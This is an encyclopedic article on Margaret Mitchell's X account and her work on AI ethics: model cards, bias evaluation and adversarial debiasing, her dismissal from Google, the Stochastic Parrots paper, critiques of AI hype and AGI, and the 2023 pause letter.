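# Margaret Mitchell's X account (@mmitchell_ai) on AI ethics and governance

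## The account, its author and its readers

@mmitchell_ai is the X account of Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence and is chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. Mitchell posts about how AI systems treat different groups of people, the claims companies make about their products, and how much autonomy software should have. X was called Twitter until July 2023, so news reports describe the older posts as tweets.

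### Career

Mitchell came to AI ethics from the study of language. Her doctoral thesis at the University of Aberdeen was about how a computer can refer to an object that both speaker and listener can see. According to her biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she also worked at Oregon Health and Science University from 2005 to 2012 on language technology for people with neurological disorders and for people who cannot speak. After a postdoc at Johns Hopkins, she joined Microsoft Research in 2013, where she worked on software that turns images into sentences and led research for Seeing AI, an app that reads text and describes surroundings aloud to blind people.

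She moved to Google in November 2016, where she founded the Ethical AI team and later co-led it with Timnit Gebru. Her best-known work, the model card, dates from this period. It is a short document published with a model that states the model's intended uses, test results and limits. She left in February 2021. According to TIME, Mitchell and Gebru say Google forced them out over a paper critical of large language models, while Google said it fired Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct and that Gebru resigned.

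Mitchell joined Hugging Face in August 2021, when it was a five-year-old New York company of 60 people. An article in Tech Brew (2021) described her first job there as leading work on data governance, roughly the question of who may decide what goes into a training set and on what terms. Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish models, datasets and small demonstration programs, most of which anyone can download. The company therefore profits from some of what Mitchell argues for, such as open models and better documentation. This doesn't make her arguments worse, but she isn't a disinterested outsider.

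### Language models and AI agents

Most of the account's arguments are about two kinds of software. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The training program then compares this guess with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the real one would have scored a little higher. After an enormous number of such corrections the model can write: it picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of these steps,

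P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one fragment given everything before it.

That formula does not measure whether a sentence is true. Fortune (2023) gave this as the reason chatbots "hallucinate", or produce plausible text that is not factual. Its example was a public demonstration in which Google's chatbot Bard credited the wrong telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system. Developers now add a good deal of further training on top of prediction, and current models do things that nobody would call autocomplete. One of the oldest disputes on the account is whether the word "prediction" explains what such systems can and cannot do.

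An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. Usually, a person states the goal, the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and pastes the result back into the model's text, and the cycle repeats with the model's next command. In 2025, Mitchell and three colleagues adopted a definition based on an agent's ability to make plans that fit its particular context. Mitchell discussed this definition with the host of All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*.

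In the summer of 2026, for example, Hugging Face invited the public to pick a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, and have a coding agent try to reproduce it (*Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). Hugging Face and the research site alphaXiv wrote the instructions for the agent, and the human may only have to choose the paper. The agent must set up a logbook, find the paper's main claims, try to reproduce each one while recording what happens, write a summary, check the logbook's format and publish it.

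### What the account posts about

The account had 81,800 followers in June 2026, according to a profile of it on Digg, a news aggregator. Its bio mentions steering AI towards long-term positive goals and refers readers to Mitchell's account on Bluesky, a rival network.

Digg also sorted 200 recent posts by topic. AI ethics made up 40.9%, evaluation (how to test models) 16%, policy 12.8% and peer review 10.3%. "Stochastic parrots", a 2021 metaphor for language models that Mitchell helped to coin, made up 5.8%, agents 4.9%, hallucinations 4.8% and open source 4.7%.

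Digg chose these labels, and the largest, "AI ethics", could cover nearly anything Mitchell writes. A share of 40.9% of 200 posts would be 81.8 posts, and only one of the eight shares, the 16%, gives a whole number, so Digg must have weighted the posts, split them between topics or left some out. The period is also short, and a topic with 5% of 200 posts has only about ten, which one long argument over a weekend could produce. Neither model cards nor human extinction has a label, although Mitchell is well known for her views on both. The breakdown is decent evidence that in mid-2026 Mitchell posted more about testing and academic publishing than a newspaper reader would guess, but it can't show what the account has covered since it began.

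### Two exchanges

On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The reporter, Scott Pelley, said that a Google program had adapted by itself to Bengali, a language it was not trained to know. Mitchell (2023) responded with a thread the next day. She wrote in the opening post that the claim "appears to be a lie", and she invited others to say what they had found.

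Her evidence came from Google's paper on the program, a language model called PaLM. The paper listed the languages in the training text, and BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of that text. A small fraction of a very large body of text can still be plenty to learn from. Mitchell explained that a model trained on some Bengali, when prompted in Bengali, "will quite easily slide into what it knows".

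Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed to have left Bengali out. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had picked up translation and question answering without being trained to do either. The 0.026% figure refutes what Pelley told viewers, but not Google's narrower claim. If a model learns to translate without being given paired sentences in the two languages, that still calls for an explanation, whether or not one calls the ability "emergent".

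The thread's claims about motive are weaker. Mitchell called the segment "disinformation" that served Google's public relations, and in a post quoted by The Daily Beast she suspected that Google's executives "literally don't understand how it works". But a year earlier, on stage at Google's developer conference, Pichai had described the Bengali result quite carefully, saying that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English. So at least one executive had been given the accurate version. In the broadcast, it was the reporter who made the false statement. James Manyika, a Google vice president, did make a loose claim, that with very little prompting the model could translate "all of Bengali", and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked in her own thread how anyone had tested that. Carelessness at CBS and Google's willingness to leave the mistake uncorrected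 would explain all of this without anyone having lied.

In the other, more recent exchange, Mitchell discussed the ICML project's results in a reply to Thomas Dietterich (@tdietterich), a veteran machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University. The project closed on 2 August 2026, so the reply is no older than that. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants and their agents produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and participants reproduced 266 papers in full. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

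A single disputed claim was enough to put a paper in the 23%, and the agents extracted 35,908 claims, about sixteen per paper, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the papers are wrong. If each of sixteen claims had an independent 1.6% chance of ending up disputed, the share of papers with at least one disputed claim would be 1 − 0.984¹⁶, or about 23%. The real claims are surely not independent, but the calculation shows how a low rate of disputes per claim can produce a high rate per paper.

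There are other reasons to treat the results with care. Participants chose their papers, so the 2,226 are not a random sample. An automated judge gave the verdicts. Under the rules (Hugging Face, 2026), a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a small-scale reproduction earned one, and anything else earned none. It is sensible to give equal points for confirming and refuting a paper, but less sensible to give none for an inconclusive result, because that rewards participants for reaching a verdict on thin evidence. Different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed falsifications turned out on review to be mistaken.

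Still, the agents found real errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a training objective that differed between a paper's mathematics and its code, and test scores distorted by the filler symbols used to make inputs equal in length. Some of the authors the project contacted confirmed the errors and began correcting them. Abid also concludes that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions and to judge results that don't reduce to a number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Passi 2026), a position paper Mitchell co-wrote, raises a related worry, arguing that long use of AI systems wears down the skills people need to check them. If so, a project like this one may erode the expertise it depends on.

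Both exchanges are, in a way, about documentation. In 2023 Mitchell used a table in a technical paper to correct a television programme, and the 2026 exchange concerned a public collection of logbooks that anyone could read and dispute.

### Who reads it

The account's followers include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, and some of those companies' sharpest critics. This mixture is less common than it may seem, because people in AI ethics and people in the large laboratories often read different things. But people also follow accounts they disagree with, or that they followed years ago and no longer see, so a list of followers doesn't show whether anybody changed a model, a policy or an opinion because of a post.

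Quotation by others is better evidence, and the Bengali thread is the clearest case. The writer Azeem Azhar praised it the following day as "detective work". BuzzFeed News built a story around it and Bender's thread, and asked Google about the criticism. Google then said on the record that PaLM's training text had included Bengali. The thread therefore led, through a reporter, to a public clarification from the company, though Mitchell shares the credit with Bender. CBS gave BuzzFeed News no comment on the record, and Google did not answer The Daily Beast.

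The account's standing is harder to separate from its author's. *TIME* has named Mitchell among the world's most influential people, and TIME's *Margaret Mitchell* places her in a "third camp" between those who expect AI to bring utopia and those who expect catastrophe. Such honours are for her two decades of research and her very public break with Google. Reporters probably quoted the thread partly because a former head of Google's ethics team had written it. The same 0.026% figure would have been just as true if a graduate student with 300 followers had posted it, but it might have received no attention.

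### Limits of the record

An X account is a poor archive. X shows only a selection of an account's posts to visitors who have not logged in, users can delete their posts, and a reply makes little sense once the post it answered is gone. What survives elsewhere is what other people chose to keep. From the Bengali thread, a link-sharing site kept the opening post, BuzzFeed News the explanation of prompting, and The Daily Beast the remark about executives who don't understand their own product. Reporters tend to quote sharp remarks, so the quoted record very likely makes the account look angrier than a month of reading it would.

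Mitchell posts on Bluesky as well as X, and sometimes on Hugging Face, so a screenshot or bare quotation often doesn't show which site a post came from. For example, a note on her Hugging Face profile announcing a newsletter about the ethics of agents looks just like a tweet, including the sparkly emoji. The Bengali thread can be placed on Twitter because reporters named it as the source within days. The reply to Dietterich is probably from X, because it uses the plain handle @tdietterich, as posts on X do. Full Bluesky handles end in a web domain, but people shorten them in conversation, so the handle doesn't rule out Bluesky.

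## 2018 to 2021: Model cards, bias and the dismissal from Google

### The model card

Mitchell was arguing for better documentation long before the Bengali thread. In October 2018 she and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) that anyone who releases a trained model should also publish a page or two about it. They took the idea from older industries. Makers of electronic parts publish datasheets on how a component performs under different test conditions, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by categories such as age, race and gender. Machine learning had no such custom, and a model's failures were often discovered only when the people affected complained.

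The proposed card has nine sections. The table lists what belongs in each, with entries from a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What it should contain | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a neural network first trained on face recognition |
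| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change the results, and which of these the developers tested | Tested: gender and age. Relevant but untested: race, skin type, camera, lighting, humidity |
| Metrics | Measures of error and the reasons for choosing them, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
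| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developers chose them, any preprocessing | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
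| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, uses affecting health or safety, possible harms, steps taken against them | Public figures only; no new information inferred about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything left over, such as missing groups or further tests | Only two gender labels; no data on race or skin type |

"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, lets companies keep their training methods secret. Where a company can't describe its training data in full, the paper asks only for basic facts about it.

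The smile detector's card reports four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of faces labeled as smiling that are actually unsmiling, and the false omission rate is the share of faces labeled as not smiling that are actually smiling. All four rates were between 0.04 and 0.14.

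The results were less even across groups. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, and men as a whole had a higher false negative rate than women. Mitchell and colleagues suggested further training on pictures of older men. But older men may have smiled less in the photos, which would also raise their false discovery rate. If a model catches 90% of smiles in every group and mislabels 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling, 10% of its "smiling" labels will be wrong in a group where half the faces are smiling, and 25% will be wrong in a group where only a quarter are.

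The paper's other sample card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed much more evenly across such terms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want a new card with every release.

### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's results separately for each group instead of as one average. In an invented example, a face-recognition program makes errors on 45 of the 900 people in one group (5%) and 25 of the 100 people in another (25%). Its overall error rate is 70 in 1,000, or 7%. A buyer who sees only that average can't tell that the program fails one in four people in the smaller group. If the smaller group's error rate rose to 35%, the average would rise only to 8%.

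Error rates measured on small groups are imprecise. With 25 errors among 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 17% to 33%, so a model card should give the interval as well as the rate.

Splitting results by one characteristic at a time can also hide differences. Suppose the error rate is 5% for younger men and older women, and 15% for older men and younger women, with equal numbers of each. Men, women, younger people and older people would then all have an error rate of 10%. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with Emma DeGraffenreid's 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court saw that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people as factory workers, but missed that the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so Black women had no chance of a job.

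### Adversarial debiasing

Earlier in 2018, *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell) had described a way to reduce such gaps between groups during training, rather than just measure them. Deleting the column for sex or race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other columns carry much of the same information. In a toy example, Zhang and colleagues found that the debiased model needed the group label, which it gave a negative weight to cancel the effect of group membership on the other input.

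The method uses two models. A predictor learns the task, for example whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. An adversary, which can be much simpler, receives the predictor's output and learns to guess the protected attribute, here the person's sex. Each round of training first adjusts the adversary so that its guesses improve. It then changes the predictor's weights, W, by the rule

W ← W − η (g − proj_h(g) − αh).

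Here g is the gradient of the predictor's error, the direction of change in the weights that raises that error fastest. The gradient of the adversary's error is h, η is the step size, and α sets how strongly the update works against the adversary. Subtracting g makes the predictions more accurate. The middle term, proj_h(g), is the part of g that lies along h, and removing it prevents the predictor from becoming more accurate in a way that also helps the adversary. The last term moves the weights in the direction that increases the adversary's error. If training succeeds, the adversary is left with no useful information.

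The definition of fairness that the model is trained to meet depends on the adversary's inputs. Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the true outcome and Z is the protected attribute.

- Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of Z, so that the model predicts a high income equally often for men and women. The adversary gets only Ŷ.
- Equality of odds requires Ŷ to be independent of Z among people with the same Y. Men and women then have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The adversary gets both Ŷ and Y.
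- Equality of opportunity requires this for only one value of Y, such as high earners. The adversary trains only on those people.

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues tried to achieve equality of odds on a standard set of census records. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates changed as follows.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
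| False positives | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between the sexes are too small to be statistically significant, so the method achieved its aim. But the false negative rates converged because the model got worse at identifying high-earning men, finding 1,840 of the 3,256 in the test data instead of 2,062. It found 327 of the 590 high-earning women, up from 325 before debiasing. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. If a bank lent to everyone the model classified as a high earner, 193 more low-earning women would get a loan and 222 high-earning men would lose one. The debiased model is also still far from demographic parity, since it predicts a high income for about 12% of women and 22% of men.

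Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their proofs depend on mathematical conditions that neural networks seldom meet, and that training could quickly diverge with the wrong settings. They had to raise α gradually because otherwise the model often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds.

### How developers fill in the cards today

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file that supplies much of a model's web page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models there and found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of about 238 words. When developers adapt an existing model, the new model's card tends to be shorter than the original's and is more often a template or automatically generated.

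*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found model cards for 498. It found safety-specific fields for 75%, but only 183 had any keyword about harmful bias or homogenization. Bias was the problem that Mitchell and colleagues most wanted cards to expose. A model's popularity had almost no relation to the depth of its card. The developer mattered more, as cards from Google and Meta had many more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

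Developers document a model's technical details more often than its risks. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang read 100 model cards and found the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. An earlier count of 32,000 cards, cited in *RiskRAG* (2025), found a section on risks and limitations in 17% of them, and in 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models.

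*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the lowest figures. An automated tool checked 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that the model-card fields were on average 19.5% complete. It found datasets for 39% of models, limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%. It also found no intended uses or evaluation metrics for any model, which can't be right if nine cards in ten in the smaller sample had metrics. The zeros probably reflect the tool and the lack of a common format more than missing text, since usage information appeared under 97 different headings in the 100 cards studied by Mamirov and colleagues.

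### Can developers be trusted to document themselves?

People who write a model card usually want others to use the model. They can choose flattering tests or leave out awkward results, and generally nobody checks. Mitchell and colleagues conceded this in 2018, writing that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that any standard could soon rule out misleading cards, so they also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

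Later evidence has mostly supported this worry. Mamirov and colleagues point to weak incentives, since good documentation takes time and may reveal trade secrets, while a poor card has few consequences for the developer. Chae and colleagues found many safety sections that warn of harmful output without naming a test or a known failure, so readers have nothing to check. Voluntary openness can also decline. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores the companies that build large general-purpose models, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.

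Defenders of model cards argue that thin cards should be improved and backed by other measures. Chae and colleagues would add a standard safety template covering a model's ancestry and the tests it went through, and back the card with usage policies and licences that a court could enforce. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues for cards that describe whole systems, because risk also depends on the data and the product around a model. Developers may also benefit from the effort, since *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports a moderate effect of model cards on downloads. This seems to conflict with the finding that a model's popularity is unrelated to the depth of its card, but that finding comes from a study of only the 500 most popular models, which could easily miss such an effect.

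A better defence, perhaps, is that even a self-serving document commits its writer to something. Mitchell could use the list of PaLM's training languages in 2023 because Google had written it and could hardly disown it. This works only where the developer has written something specific, and in most cases the law doesn't yet require that. The disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act and California's transparency act apply mainly to models trained with enormous amounts of computing, which excludes nearly everything on Hugging Face.

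### The break with Google

In late 2020 Google's managers objected to a paper Gebru and Mitchell had written with others on the risks of large language models. The paper introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". The managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not tell her. Google refused and ended her employment at once.

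Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned. According to Data Center Dynamics, he also said she had submitted the paper at a day's notice and that it "ignored too much relevant research". Gebru said Google fired her. Her offer to settle a leaving date later is hard to read as an immediate resignation, though it gave Google a chance to treat it as one. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

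Gebru had also emailed colleagues about the company's treatment of women and minorities. In the email, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she warned them that "writing more documents" would only tire them out, and recommended pressure from outside. She meant internal paperwork about diversity, not documentation such as the model card, which she had co-authored.

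Mitchell took up Gebru's case on Twitter. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported that she pinned a post linking to a document in which she blamed Gebru's firing on racism and sexism at Google. On 19 January 2021 she posted about a meeting that Pichai planned with leaders of historically Black colleges. She wrote that a company with a problem of "consistently alienating Black women" could try to undo the damage or could look for more Black people to like it. She called the second option "the tokenism approach".

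Google's systems locked her account the same day. Axios' *Google is investigating the actions of another top AI ethicist* (2021) reported the company's explanation that an automatic rule had detected that the account had taken thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been running scripts through her own messages to find examples of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, whose *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021) called the two cases together an attack on people trying to make Google's technology more ethical.

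The lockout lasted until 19 February. That day @mmitchell_ai posted that she was "in too much pain to articulate much of anything useful". She wrote that firing Gebru had created "a domino effect of trauma" and that Google was increasingly punishing the team for it. A minute later she posted "I'm fired", which most newspapers quoted. Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) includes both posts.

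Google told Axios that a review had confirmed several breaches of its conduct and security rules, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021)). Mitchell did not respond to Reuters' request for comment (Reuters' *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* (2021)). She and Gebru had already warned that Google was starting to censor research critical of its products, according to Capacity Media.

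Both accounts could be partly true. Mitchell could have broken a security rule while gathering evidence of real discrimination, and Google could have had a valid ground for dismissing her and also welcomed the chance to use it. Google's public statements identified neither the files nor the people who received them, so an outsider can't judge how serious the breach was, or whether the company would have fired a manager who had caused it less trouble for the same breach. If the lockout was automatic, as Google said, its timing is weak evidence of retaliation for that day's post, but people made the decision to dismiss her a month later.

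On the day it fired Mitchell, Google finished its internal inquiry into Gebru's exit. It kept the findings private, but Dean apologised to staff for how he had handled her exit, and the company promised to tie executives' pay to progress on diversity.

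## From 2021: Language models, AI hype and warnings of extinction

The paper behind the dispute at Google began as a private Twitter conversation between Bender and Gebru, according to slides from a talk by Bender (2022). Four more authors then joined from Google, including Mitchell. The work had seven authors, but the published version lists only four, including Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". It came out in March 2021, a few weeks after Google dismissed her.

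### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models had become too big. BERT, a 2019 model, had 340 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, from early 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters, about 4,600 times as many, and learned from 745 gigabytes of text, about 47 times as much.

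Growth like this takes a lot of money and electricity. Bender and colleagues argued that the communities most exposed to environmental damage are the least likely to benefit from the models, and they wanted researchers to weigh the expense and environmental damage before starting a project.

They also worried about the training text. Text from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints and contains prejudice that a model can reproduce, and the larger the collection, the harder it is to know what is in it. They called the backlog of undocumented data "documentation debt" and recommended building datasets no larger than their makers can document. This is more or less the argument for model cards, applied to data. Mitchell had encountered the problem at Microsoft. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) recalls showing an image-captioning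 system photos of a huge oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system described the explosion as great because its training data was mostly cheerful.

Bender and colleagues called a language model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means involving chance). They described it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on what it has learned about which forms tend to go together, "without any reference to meaning". People assume that somebody meant something by fluent text, so the public may trust text that nobody vouches for, and researchers may mistake a high test score for understanding. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Bender and colleagues also warned that applications built to "believably mimic humans" carry a "risk of extreme harms".

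In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues defined language models as systems trained to predict text. That definition excludes chess programs and programs that look for tumours in scans, so the paper doesn't support the slogan "AI is a stochastic parrot".

People who repeat the phrase often treat three separate claims as one: that a model's text expresses nobody's intention, that companies overstate what AI can do, and that talk of human extinction helps those companies and draws attention away from people AI already harms. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a program without intentions might still prove theorems, and a company might be building something dangerous even if it exaggerates what its AI can do.

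### Does a language model mean anything by its text?

In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges accepts many of the paper's ethical concerns and thinks they belonged in a separate paper. Gyges calls the claim about meaning "either irrelevant or completely wrong in every detail".

The claim about meaning is difficult partly because it has several parts, each of which needs its own evidence. One sentence in the key passage denies that a model's text has an intention to communicate behind it, that it rests on some picture of the world, and that it takes account of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio (2026), who is sympathetic to the paper and has written another with Mitchell, went through the passage line by line in *🎯🦜* in October 2026, after Bender and Mitchell had both published updates on the metaphor that year.

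Salvaggio argues that he writes because he wants to tell the reader something, whereas a model writes because it was prompted. Although the training text is full of people telling each other things, he says it preserves the form of their messages but not the wish behind them.

This argument is fairly persuasive for a model that only continues text. It is less persuasive for an agent that emails an airline to change a booking and, when that fails, sends a second email worded differently. The second email has a purpose in some functional sense. Whether that amounts to intent depends on whether intent requires experience, or being answerable for what one says, and no test of ability can settle that. So the claim about intent isn't refuted, but we can infer little from it about what a model can do.

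The claim that language models have no model of the world has held up less well. Bender and colleagues relied on 2020 work by Bender and Alexander Koller, who wrote that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Language models now do far harder sums. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could estimate a place's location from a model's internal numbers as it processed the place's name, which suggests that the model had learned something like a map from text alone. Critics answered that the term "world model" is so vague that it encourages inflated claims.

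Salvaggio doubts that live data makes much difference. A chatbot with access to a timetable can confirm that a train has left, but it still receives that news as text. A passenger reading the departure board also gets the news as text, yet nobody concludes that the passenger doesn't know where the train is. However, the passenger has seen trains, which will matter a lot to people who think meaning requires contact with the physical world.

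Salvaggio finds the part about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which fits the text to an imagined reader. Chatbots trained this way also fall partly outside the paper's own definition, because they no longer learn only by predicting text. A defender can therefore say that later systems don't refute the paper, but must then admit that it doesn't fully describe them.

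### Overstated abilities

Mitchell's thread of 17 April 2023 about *60 Minutes* is the account's best-known attack on AI hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence about what AI can do or will soon do. BuzzFeed News quoted her general claim in the thread that AI can't "speak well-formed languages that you've never had access to".

Five days earlier, on 12 April 2023, she had posted a thread about a more mundane kind of overstatement. Some companies say they are open about their "training data" when they have described only the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. Most of what a model learns from is the text used before fine-tuning, so a company can sound open while keeping most of its data secret. Her Senate testimony links to the thread, and the number in the thread's web address encodes the time of posting.

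She was still questioning the Bengali claim in September 2024. In a footnote to the testimony, she doubted even Pichai's more careful version, that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English, because developers seldom know their training data that well. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), by Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues at Google, reported more than 30 million translated pairs across at least 44 languages in PaLM's training text. That makes Pichai's version hard to believe, though it doesn't by itself show that any of the pairs were in Bengali.

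Her corrections of particular claims have mostly held up, but the broader impression that AI's abilities are thin has not. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour, on easier tasks, in March 2025. These figures are the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, and the tasks are largely software, so they don't mean that a model can replace someone for three working days, but they do show abilities well beyond autocomplete.

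Mathematics is a harder test of the critics' views. In November 2026, work with AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. The same month, OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in a standard model of computation. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026) describes the result and how the proof was checked with Lean, a program that rejects any proof with a gap, however fluent the writing.

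Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". A defender could fairly reply that formal proof is such a task, since Lean works on symbols without understanding them. But if manipulating form includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, the claim places little limit on what language models can do.

The proofs also bear on Mitchell's argument to the Senate that one can predict a model's behaviour from its training data. She noted a disagreement about whether a model can produce something with no counterpart in that data. The problems were open, so their proofs can't have been in the data, though the ingredients may have been, as they are for human mathematicians. Her remark that "general purpose" is a myth holds up better. She meant that people who call a system general haven't said which tasks it can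 do, which buyers still need to know.

### Against AGI as a goal

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give it up as the field's guiding aim. Its sixteen authors include Salvaggio and Mitchell, who is listed fifteenth and is one of five contacts. She signed the paper and helped to write it, but calling it hers would be a stretch.

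They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals and that, in their view, talk of AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | Researchers, companies and reporters all say "AGI" and mean different things |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague aims lead to claims that nobody can refute | A paper treats linking objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
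| Presuming value-neutrality | Choices about values pass as technical ones | Definitions of "universal intelligence" that don't examine which abilities are worth having |
| Goal lottery | Money, luck or fashion picks the goal | Researchers chase top benchmark scores that predict little about real use |
| Generality debt | Developers put off deciding what a tool is for | Nobody can test a system under normal conditions if its maker advertises it for any conditions |
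| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | Only a few companies can afford the computing |

OpenAI, for example, publicly defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to reporting cited in the paper, its agreement with Microsoft instead tested whether OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet either standard without meeting the other.

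Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and giving other disciplines and the people affected a larger role. They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. A group led by Meredith Morris, for example, proposed levels of AGI modelled on the standard levels for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think the word now has too many utopian and dystopian associations for careful definitions to fix, and that AGI appeals to people as a goal largely because it is a single goal.

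The paper suggests that if the field must have an overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. The problem with this goal is that it is hard to disagree with. It is no more specific than AGI, and every AI company already claims to have it. The results of late 2026 are also awkward for the paper's argument, since the companies most committed to AGI produced some of them. One could answer that a proof or a speed record is the kind of specific, checkable goal the paper recommends. Still, these companies evidently did good mathematics while pursuing a vague goal.

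### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk signed it, and his foundation was a major donor to FLI. The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper among its evidence.

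Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Mitchell as saying that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She added that ignoring "active harms" was a privilege that some people don't have. She also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, a practical problem any regulator would have had to face. She made these remarks to a reporter, though people sometimes share them as tweets.

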